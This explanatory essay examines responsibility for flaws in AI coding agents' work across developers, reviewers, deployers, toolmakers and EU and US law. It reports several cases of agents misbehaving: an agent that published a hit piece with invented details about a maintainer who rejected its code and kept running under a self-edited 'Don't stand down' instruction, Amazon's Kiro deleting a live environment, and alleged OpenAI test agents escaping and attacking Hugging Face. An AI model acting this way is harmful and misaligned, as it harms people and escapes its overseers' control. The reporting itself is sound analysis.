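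Ben might also say he had too little time. That can excuse a shallow review, but rarely an approval. Like Ana with her 20-minute deadline, he could have said which part he hadn't read, since GitHub lets reviewers comment without approving. He has a better excuse if his manager punishes delays.

A third defence is that Ana sent him something much harder to check than it needed to be. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that 77.8% of the 239 practitioners they surveyed said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The researchers call the extra work "reviewability debt", which arises when a pull request looks finished but the reviewer still has to work out what it is for, how it was tested, or who will maintain it.

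Of the 128 respondents who gave usable answers about the effort of reviewing, 43% described strain or frustration at doing work that the submitter should have done. One wrote that it feels unfair and unsustainable "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". These are reviewers' own accounts, and the submitters might describe the same exchanges differently.

Holding only the approver responsible would make this worse. Suppose Ana could explain in ten minutes how the download feature chooses a file, while Ben, the approver, would need an hour to work it out from the code. If Ben takes all the blame for any flaw, Ana has little reason to spend the ten minutes. The company would then pay for an hour of Ben's time or, more likely, Ben would approve the code without working it out.

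Reviewers can refuse to start until the submitter has done their part. In the survey, 66.5% wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before review, and 56.9% wanted a clear description. Many said they put off very large or vaguely described changes. Some proposed limiting how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open, or requiring a specialist to review any that affect permissions or passwords. A reviewer who can send back an unexplained change without getting into trouble has much less excuse for approving one.

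Rahman and colleagues also asked how likely people were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its tests. For documentation, 85.4% said they were likely or very likely to accept a human-written change, and 66.9% an AI-written one. For security-sensitive code, the shares were 8.4% and 5.4%. The order and wording of the questions may have exaggerated the gap between human and AI code, but few said they were likely to accept unexplained security-sensitive code from either source.

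The download feature took a file name from strangers and opened that file on a server full of customers' documents. If Ben was free to delay the change, he should have asked Ana how it kept those strangers out of other folders, and he deserves blame for approving it without an answer. This is true even if he didn't think of a download button as security-sensitive, and even if people are less strict in practice than in a survey.

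## The case for holding the agent's deployer responsible

The platform team's settings let Ben approve the download feature alone, and the same settings applied to every other change the agent drafted. More careful people in Ana's and Ben's places might have stopped this flaw, but their care would not have prevented the next one in a change that two other colleagues handled.

### What a deployer controls

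A deployer can decide what the agent is allowed to do, which tasks it may take, what must happen before a merge, how many changes the agent produces and how much time reviewers get. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition of "deployer".) Someone who only types a prompt decides none of these things. Ana, for example, chose what to ask for but couldn't change the number of approvals. The tool provider decides which settings exist and what their defaults are, but not which of a customer's repositories the agent can reach.

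In a company, these powers rarely belong to one team. The platform team sets permissions and merge rules, Ana's manager sets her deadlines, and someone else decides how many reviewers to hire. The deployer is therefore the company, and the platform team is responsible for only part of what the company controls.

A developer can also make a deployer's decision. If Ana switches off the agent's permission requests on her own laptop, she has changed what it can do without asking, and she should answer for that change separately from the code. Such choices seem to be common. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, the freedom given to agents varied a lot between developers and much less between kinds of task. But if the company could have locked the setting and didn't, it chose to leave the decision to her.

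A freelancer who works alone both deploys the agent and commits its code. Holding her responsible as the deployer adds no one else to blame, but it makes her answerable for the access she gave the agent as well as for the code. She may have read every line the agent wrote and still have given it the password to her live database when a copy would have been enough. If the agent then wipes the database, her careful reading is no defence, because the deletion was not in the code she read.

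### An agent in strangers' projects

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then looked up his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. It later posted an apology. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that whoever deploys such an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it is running on.

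The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared, but nobody can verify this. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person had been posing as an agent.

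If there was an agent, its operator was the deployer. They chose its task, gave it its own accounts and let it publish without asking for approval. They also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent did. The only thing they didn't control was matplotlib's check before a merge, so the definition of a deployer can't depend on setting the merge rules. A project that receives an agent's pull requests hasn't deployed the agent, even though it decides which ones to merge. Matplotlib's check worked, and the harm came from a blog post that no code reviewer could have blocked.

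The agent could edit the text file that set out its personality, and the operator didn't know when lines such as "Don't stand down" were added. That is some excuse for not foreseeing this particular post, but the operator had chosen to let the agent run with an instruction file they weren't checking. The excuse also no longer applied once they learned of the complaints. They told the agent to "act more professional" and, for reasons they haven't explained, kept it running for six days after the attack.

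The case is an example of a deployer who is easy to define but very hard to hold responsible. Shambaugh could ask the operator to shut the agent down, but he could not force them to. A code-hosting site could help by requiring a verified human contact for every automated account, although people could avoid this by running their agents through ordinary accounts.

### Whether the settings make the difference

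The argument for holding deployers responsible starts with their control over the conditions under which flaws get through. They can adjust those conditions for all future code changes at once, which is easier than making every developer more careful. They also benefit from the speed that agents bring. So they should answer for the flaws that their conditions let through.

Ordinary companies are poor evidence of how much the conditions matter, because those with strict rules probably also have better developers. An experiment can keep the AI model the same and change only how people deploy it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening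 reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on these data, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

The teams' programs generally caught fewer sepsis cases than those written by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams, so their programs missed, on average, 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. But on a second job, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A deployer who had tried a team of agents on one job would have learned little about how it would do on the other.

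Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. The agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agents' advantage shrank by 84%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. The link was also weaker for the news recommender.

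Ana's flaw could easily arise if one agent wrote the code that receives the file name and another wrote the code that opens the file. Each could do exactly what the manager agent asked and leave the check to the other.

More review didn't reliably help, even when the reviewing agents were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis job, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety wasn't enough. In the best remedy, the manager agent wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and made one coding agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file. Together, these two measures brought the sepsis teams back to the single agents' level with every model, and they nearly closed the gap on the recommender with every model except Opus 4.6. Either measure alone was less dependable.

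The safety of the same model's programs varied greatly with how the researchers organised the agents, a choice that belongs to the deployer in a company. This is good evidence that a deployer's decisions can matter a great deal, although all the models came from Anthropic, and choosing between two incompatible goals is different from overlooking a security flaw. It does not show that every flaw is due to the deployer's decisions. The race condition that Torvalds missed could go undetected even with very good settings.

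### Cheap rules and expensive ones

How much work it takes the deployer to prevent flaws depends on how well its rules target risky changes. Suppose a second approval takes half an hour. If the platform team requires one for all 1,000 changes the agents make in a year, the approvals take 500 hours. If it requires one only for the 50 changes that open files or check passwords, they take 25 hours, but somebody has to identify those 50. A code-owner rule can select changes by folder, but it could miss Ana's feature if the feature is in a folder full of harmless buttons. The deployer therefore needs developers like Ana to point out the risky changes for the narrower rule to work.

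The deployer can also limit the damage from flaws that nobody catches. If the server had allowed the download feature to read only the downloads folder, the missing check would have exposed nothing outside it. Developers seem to want this kind of protection. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. The people who run the company's live database can build an undo function for it more easily than Ana can.

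The deployer's gain is a weaker reason for holding it responsible. Ana gains from the agent too, since most developers in the same survey said agents had lightened their workload. Customers also gain when features arrive sooner, and nobody would hold them responsible for the flaws. Gain matters when whoever gains also has control. A company that decides to release code faster, and earns money by doing so, shouldn't leave its customers to bear the losses. This argument is about who should pay and has little to do with blame. The matplotlib agent's operator, who described the project as a social experiment, may have earned nothing from it and still deserves blame.

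### "User error, not AI error"

In mid-December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending broke down in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" the service ran in. According to GeekWire, the newspaper based this on four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. The harm came from the agent's actions on a running system, so asking who committed or approved the code wouldn't help an investigator much.

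In a public statement the next day, Amazon disputed the report and blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning a set of permissions that had been set up wrongly. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand, described the event as extremely limited, and said no customer had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites Amazon's further explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon therefore called the incident "user error, not AI error". The Financial Times had also reported a second incident, which Amazon said didn't happen in its cloud business. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

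The reply is a reasonable defence of Kiro, because if the role allowed its holder to delete the environment, the agent didn't bypass any access control. But Amazon both makes and uses Kiro, and the reply defends Amazon only as the maker. Employees get broader permissions than expected only when somebody grants them or fails to check them, and granting and checking permissions is the deployer's job. Amazon was the user in December, and PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take".

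The comparison with other tools also leaves out the engineer's caution. An engineer with permission to delete a live system will usually hesitate first, and may ask a colleague, while an agent with the same permission may treat deletion as an ordinary step in a repair. A role that is safe enough for the engineer can therefore be too broad for the agent, and the deployer can give the agent a narrower one. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if that is right, a mistake can do more damage when nobody pauses before acting.

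After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This safeguard was available earlier, and only the deployer could impose it. It would be unfair to treat the new rule as an admission of carelessness, because that would discourage companies from making improvements after an accident. What Amazon knew beforehand matters more. One senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", though this is a single anonymous opinion. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week. Pressing staff to use an agent gives a company more reason to check what the agent can delete.

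The engineer may share the blame. Kiro asks for permission by default, so either someone had switched the requests off or someone had agreed to the deletion, and the public accounts don't show which. An engineer who read a plain request to delete a live system and approved it made a serious mistake. Even then, one person's approval shouldn't have been enough to take a service down for hours. Amazon came close to accepting this point after a different outage, on its shopping site, when it said its own systems had let a team's error have "broader impact than it should have".

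### Careless developers and distant deployers

If the company is responsible for everything, Ana and Ben may stop checking the code. Wu and colleagues cite a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues in which 448 Microsoft developers said how much autonomy they would accept from AI. They would accept less in work where they were responsible for the outcome. Without that responsibility, they might hand over more work and check less of it. The worry is reasonable, but the survey measured what developers said they would accept, so it doesn't show that responsible developers let fewer flaws through.

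Holding the company responsible doesn't have to release its employees from responsibility, though. A company that has to compensate customers for a stolen file has a strong reason to find out what Ana read and why Ben took four minutes. The problem is worse when only Ana and Ben answer for flaws, because their managers can then shorten every deadline without facing the consequences. The objection does hold against a company that compensates its customers but never asks its developers what happened.

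The platform team has to answer for its settings, despite the further objection that it was too far from the error to be at fault. It had never seen the download feature and can't be expected to predict every mistake an agent might make, but judging its settings doesn't require assuming that it read the code. If a competent team, knowing what was known at the time, would have let a single approval suffice for code that handles requests from strangers, the platform team did its job and doesn't deserve blame, even if the company has to pay. The same is true if the rules had sent Ana's change to two specialists with plenty of time and both had missed the flaw.

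Settings can also go out of date without anyone changing them. Requiring only one approval may have been sensible when Ben's team received three pull requests a day, but reckless by the time it received 40. A deployer who increases the number of agents therefore has to review the merge rules, and having set them two years ago is a poor excuse for not doing so.

### Naming someone in the organisation

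The hardest objection to answer is that holding "the organisation" responsible may leave no particular person responsible. Customers can demand money from the company, but a person has to notice when a merge rule is out of date, and everyone may assume that is somebody else's job.

Singapore's government has tried to address this in guidance for organisations that use AI agents. The minister for digital development presented the guidance at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, tells organisations to decide which tasks are suitable for agents, limit in advance what the agents can do, and allocate responsibilities clearly, both internally and with outside parties. It also covers human accountability at critical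 points, technical controls throughout an agent's life, and transparency and training for end users, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*.

Some of this could have helped at Ana's company. A limit on the agent's tasks might have kept it away from code that opens customers' files, and a clear allocation of duties would have shown who was responsible for the one-approval rule. The framework applies whether an organisation builds its own agents or buys them. But compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out, so the companies that most need the advice can ignore it, although they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

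Dividing duties among several teams can also recreate the problem it is meant to solve, such as when the product team thinks security looks after the merge rules and security thinks the platform team does. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, one agent with the authority to fix anything was more useful than eight agents all instructed to care about safety. The result may not carry over to people, but a company has good reason to put one named person in charge of each coding agent's settings, whatever duties the teams have.

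That person must be able to see how many changes the agent produces and how quickly people approve them, and must have the power to restrict or stop the agent when reviewers can't keep up. Otherwise the owner becomes another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The company's records should also show who overruled the owner and why. If the owner asked for a second approval on code that opens files, and the head of engineering refused because it would delay releases, the head of engineering should explain the theft to the customers.

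## What law and contracts assign to companies and toolmakers

Customers whose documents an outsider has copied will probably want money as well as an explanation. They rarely need to find out who Ana and Ben are, because they pay the company, which runs the service and has more money than its developers. So whether the committer or the approver is responsible matters a great deal inside the company but may hardly come up in court.

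### Negligence and the employer

A person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would in their position and someone is harmed as a result. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI. The injured person has to prove that they were harmed and that the other person's carelessness caused it.

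In many legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause while doing their jobs, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Customers who can show that Ana or Ben was careless can therefore claim from the company. They could often sue the employee too, but they would seldom recover much money. Some laws also protect employees. California, for example, generally makes employers cover losses that their staff incur by doing their work.

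The law treats a coding agent as a tool, not an employee, and a tool can't be careless, so vicarious liability still requires a careless human. If Ana and Ben both took proper care, the customers would have to show that the company itself was negligent, for example by requiring only one approval for code that handles requests from strangers. If nobody was careless, the negligence claim fails, however serious the flaw.

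The company might answer that most of its competitors also require only one approval, which would help but wouldn't settle the matter. In a 1932 US case, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the tugs' owners responsible even though few tugs carried radios, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

### Product liability in the EU

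Under product liability law, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, explicitly applies this rule to software. It replaces a 1985 directive that left room to argue about whether a program was a product.

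The new rules cover products that companies put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The directive originally covered products marketed "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". EU countries have until 9 December to write the rules into national law, and customers will sue under those national laws.

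In its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. It also treats companies that develop software and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. But the "mere source code" of a program is not a product, because the lawmakers class it as information.

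The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the damage it causes. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can claim compensation from its importer or authorised representative. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can demand the full amount from any one of them, and the companies must settle their shares among themselves.

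Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for work, and any data they use for work. The recitals distinguish between destroying data and leaking it. Privacy infringements and purely financial losses aren't enough by themselves for a claim under the directive, although other laws may cover them.

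### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what manufacturers must do to prevent such damage. It covers hardware and software that connects to a device or a network. Manufacturers must assess the security risks, release products with safe default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. They must also check third-party components, including open-source ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

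The Act applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

These duties are the same for handwritten and AI-written code. A manufacturer can't excuse a vulnerability by showing that an agent wrote it, but the Act doesn't require a person to read every line. Good tests and scanners can count towards meeting the requirements. Services that customers use only through a website generally fall outside the Act. But if Ana's company also sells a phone app that can't work without its server, the server's software counts as part of the product.

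The EU's AI Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. Ana's company is a deployer whenever its staff use the agent. Article 26(2) applies only to deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Farrag and Saber explain that it requires these deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A rule like that would have helped Ben, but Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk.

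A program that an agent helps write can still be high-risk. If Ana's company sold software that ranks job applicants, it would have to meet the Act's requirements for that software regardless of who or what wrote the code. An employer that used the software to hire people would have the deployer's duties. The coding agent would still not be classified as high-risk.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

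Since January 2026, the California law AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The full text is in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, but Air Canada had tried it before a Canadian tribunal. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The law firm Baker Botts thinks that AB 316 only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway.

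Business groups that opposed AB 316 feared that it would also stop defendants from presenting evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final law explicitly allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. In California, neither Ana's company nor the toolmaker could defend itself by saying that the agent had left out the check on its own. The law doesn't decide how the two companies should share the blame. Ana's company could still argue that the toolmaker deserves part of it, and the toolmaker could point to Ben's four-minute approval.

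### Foreseeable behaviour and the OpenAI lawsuit

A central question in the lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI in November 2026 is whether anyone could have foreseen an agent's behaviour. In July, agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escapes in the preceding weeks, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

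These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them yet. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and it seeks penalties and court orders rather than compensation for a victim. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

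If the allegations are true, the argument from foreseeability is strong. A company is careless if harm of that general kind was likely and it failed to take reasonable precautions that were available, even if it couldn't predict exactly what the agent would do. Similarly, the owner of an aggressive dog can be careless without knowing which visitor it will bite.

Ana's company would find it even harder to claim surprise. Given published tests like Veracode's, both the company and the toolmaker could expect a year's worth of agent code to be missing some checks.

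### Whether the toolmaker could be liable

A customer who suffers damage because of Ana's feature might try to claim compensation from the company that made the agent. The customer could do this in two ways under the EU directive, but both are uncertain.

One option is to argue that the generated code is a defective component of the document service. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items, which helps the claimant. But source code alone is not a product, and it is debatable whether the toolmaker "manufactured" these 380 lines or supplied a tool that Ana's company used to manufacture them. A component maker can also escape liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or the product manufacturer's instructions. Ana never told the agent to accept any file name, so this defence looks weak unless the rest of the product caused the problem.

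The other is to argue that the coding agent is itself a defective product, since it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court has to consider how the toolmaker presents the agent and what instructions come with it. A clear warning that a person must review all code makes the agent's mistakes easier to excuse, while an advertisement promising code that is ready to release makes them harder to excuse. The toolmaker would also argue that the damage came from the company's decision to release the code without a proper check.

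This second argument is stronger when the agent causes the damage directly. Suppose the company lets the agent repair its live system, and the agent deletes customers' family photos. Ben then has no code to approve, and the customers can say that the agent itself destroyed their data. They would still have to prove that the agent was defective. If the company had let the agent delete anything without asking, the toolmaker could reply, as Amazon did about Kiro, that the user had configured it badly.

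In the United States, it isn't settled whether an AI service counts as a product. In 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT with ten claims, including two for negligence and two for product liability. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls the product liability claims the most consequential. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product could make similar claims against coding tools easier, but that case is about alleged harm to ChatGPT users. The customers at Ana's company never used the agent, and they lost private information. Many US courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss when the claimant has no contract with the defendant.

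A toolmaker could be liable for a flaw in its customer's product, but the company that sells the product is usually much easier to sue.

### What coding tools' terms require of users

Toolmakers try to reduce their risk further through contracts. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The terms generally gave users both the rights to the output and the responsibility for it, including for its legality. OpenAI's terms, for example, require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms say that use of the service is "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK".

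Treude argues that this arrangement makes sense when a person closely supervises the tool, but less so when an agent plans and makes many changes by itself. The contracts treat whatever the agent does as the user's own use of the service. That may be unfair to a user who saw nothing until the work was finished. It is easier to defend when the user is a company that chose to run the agent unattended.

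Farrag and Saber found a clause in Cursor's terms about one such choice, turning on a feature that runs code without human review. Anyone who turns it on accepts the risk of outages, data loss and security vulnerabilities, and must ensure suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring, in addition to the general duty to evaluate suggestions. Ana could turn on such a feature with one click, but only her company could provide most of those safeguards.

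GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate AI output before they use it. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the generative AI terms that GitHub introduced for enterprise customers in March 2026. They searched for 21 words and phrases that express a duty to check, such as "review" and "validate". Nine appeared in the individual terms and none in the enterprise AI terms. They also searched two related business agreements, where two of the expressions appeared, but neither expression created a duty to check output.

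Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms each contain six of the 21 expressions and an explicit duty to check. Sourcegraph, another toolmaker, also puts the duty in its AI terms for businesses. Explicit warnings therefore aren't reserved for consumers, even though business customers might be expected to know their duties. GitHub may have put the duty in a document that Farrag and Saber didn't retrieve, or it may have drafted its terms differently.

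If Ana uses her own subscription at work, she has personally promised GitHub that she will check the agent's code, but there may be no such promise if she uses her company's licence. Her customers are in the same position either way. They usually can't sue her for breaking a promise to GitHub, and a court can find the company negligent for releasing unchecked code even if no contract mentions checking.

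(It can be hard to find out which terms apply at all. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub's current terms direct business users of Copilot to a document that GitHub itself marks as out of date.)

### What contracts can't do, and what indemnities cover

A contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it. The toolmaker can use its terms to limit what Ana's company may claim from it, but those terms can't take away the rights of a customer who has never seen them. The company's own terms with that customer are also limited, because Article 15 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

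Contracts can still determine who ultimately pays. Many contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. The table shows some of the indemnities and limits that Treude found.

| Terms | Who benefits | What the clause covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer terms | Provider | Limits Anthropic's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater |
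| JetBrains | Provider | User covers claims about their inputs and outputs |
| Cursor | Provider | User covers claims about unauthorised use, breaches of law or of others' rights, and content they submit |
| Replit | Provider | User covers any loss Replit suffers because of their use of the platform |
| OpenAI, enterprise customers | Customer | OpenAI covers certain claims about output, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features |

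Suppose Ana's company paid €3,000 for the agent, and its contract limits the toolmaker's liability to that amount. If the company has to pay its customers €100,000, it can recover at most €3,000 from the toolmaker, even if the toolmaker was badly at fault. If the customers sue the toolmaker instead and win, and the contract contains an indemnity like JetBrains', the toolmaker could ask Ana's company to repay the €100,000. Either way, the company would bear nearly all of the cost. Cursor's narrower indemnity might not cover a claim about a flaw that the user neither wrote nor asked for. Courts may also refuse to enforce such clauses, for instance when the toolmaker knew of a serious danger and hid it.

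The indemnities that toolmakers give customers mostly cover intellectual property claims, such as a claim that the agent copied someone's code without permission. They don't normally cover stolen files or other damage from a security flaw. A company's lawyers could easily read "we indemnify you for output" in a sales presentation and wrongly conclude that the toolmaker will pay if the output is insecure. OpenAI also excludes its beta services, where new features tend to appear first, from its indemnity.

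A large customer can sometimes negotiate better terms, while a freelancer usually has to accept the standard ones. Treude compared published terms, so the study doesn't show what big companies have agreed privately. A toolmaker that accepted part of the cost of security flaws could spread it over all its customers.

### Ana and Ben with a paid product in the EU

Suppose Ana's company launches its document service in the EU in January 2027, charges private customers €5 a month, and adds the download feature a few weeks later. The service is a product under the new directive, and the company is its manufacturer. Ana and Ben worked on the service as employees, so the claim would normally be against the company.

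The service is probably defective, because customers are entitled to expect that strangers can't read files all over the server. Customers don't have to prove that Ana or Ben was careless. The company can't escape liability by showing that the service was safe at launch, because the directive makes manufacturers liable for defects their own updates introduce. It also can't argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available at the time, since programmers have known about path traversal for decades. The outsider's crime doesn't reduce the company's liability either.

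Even so, customers whose files the outsider only copied probably get nothing under this directive, because it doesn't cover leaks. They would have to rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to compensation for harm caused by breaches of its rules. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a leak doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. The court also accepted that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as harm. Ana's unread code and Ben's four minutes would matter much more in such a case, because the company would need evidence that it had checked the feature properly.

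Suppose the outsider also copies a file of passwords, logs in as a customer and deletes her family photos. If she has no backup and pays a specialist €600 to recover them, she can claim the €600 under the product liability rules, provided she can show that the flaw led to the deletion. A dentist who loses patient records in the same attack can't claim under these rules, because the records were used for work, and would have to rely on the contract with the company, which may limit the company's liability.

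The customer may struggle to prove her case because she can't see the company's code. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the agent's session log and the pull request. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the service was defective, although the company can try to prove otherwise. The court must presume the same if she shows that the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Once most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties apply, a breach of the Act could help a customer win her claim.

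The answer is less clear if the service launched in 2024 and only the download feature is new. The old directive still applies to products already on the market, and it is hard to say when an online service that changes every day becomes a new product. Courts will probably have to decide how much a company can change its service before the new rules apply.

### Ana and Ben with a free library

Now suppose Ana and Ben maintain an open-source library in their spare time. The agent writes the same download function, Ben approves it in four minutes, and they publish it for free. They aren't liable under the Product Liability Directive, which excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar exception. A negligence claim against them might be possible, but it would be difficult because they gave the code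 away and never dealt with the people it harmed, and because open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty.

If a company then builds the library into a paid photo app, it becomes liable for the flaw as if the code were its own. According to the recitals in the European Union's directive, the injured person can claim from that company but not from the people who supplied the library for free. The company can't expect to recover the money from Ana and Ben either, because they never promised it anything.

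Ana and Ben would lose this protection if they sold the library. They would also lose it if they offered the library in exchange for users' personal data, unless they used the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other programs. If they ask for nothing in return for the library, the duty to check its code for path traversal falls on every company that sells a product containing it.
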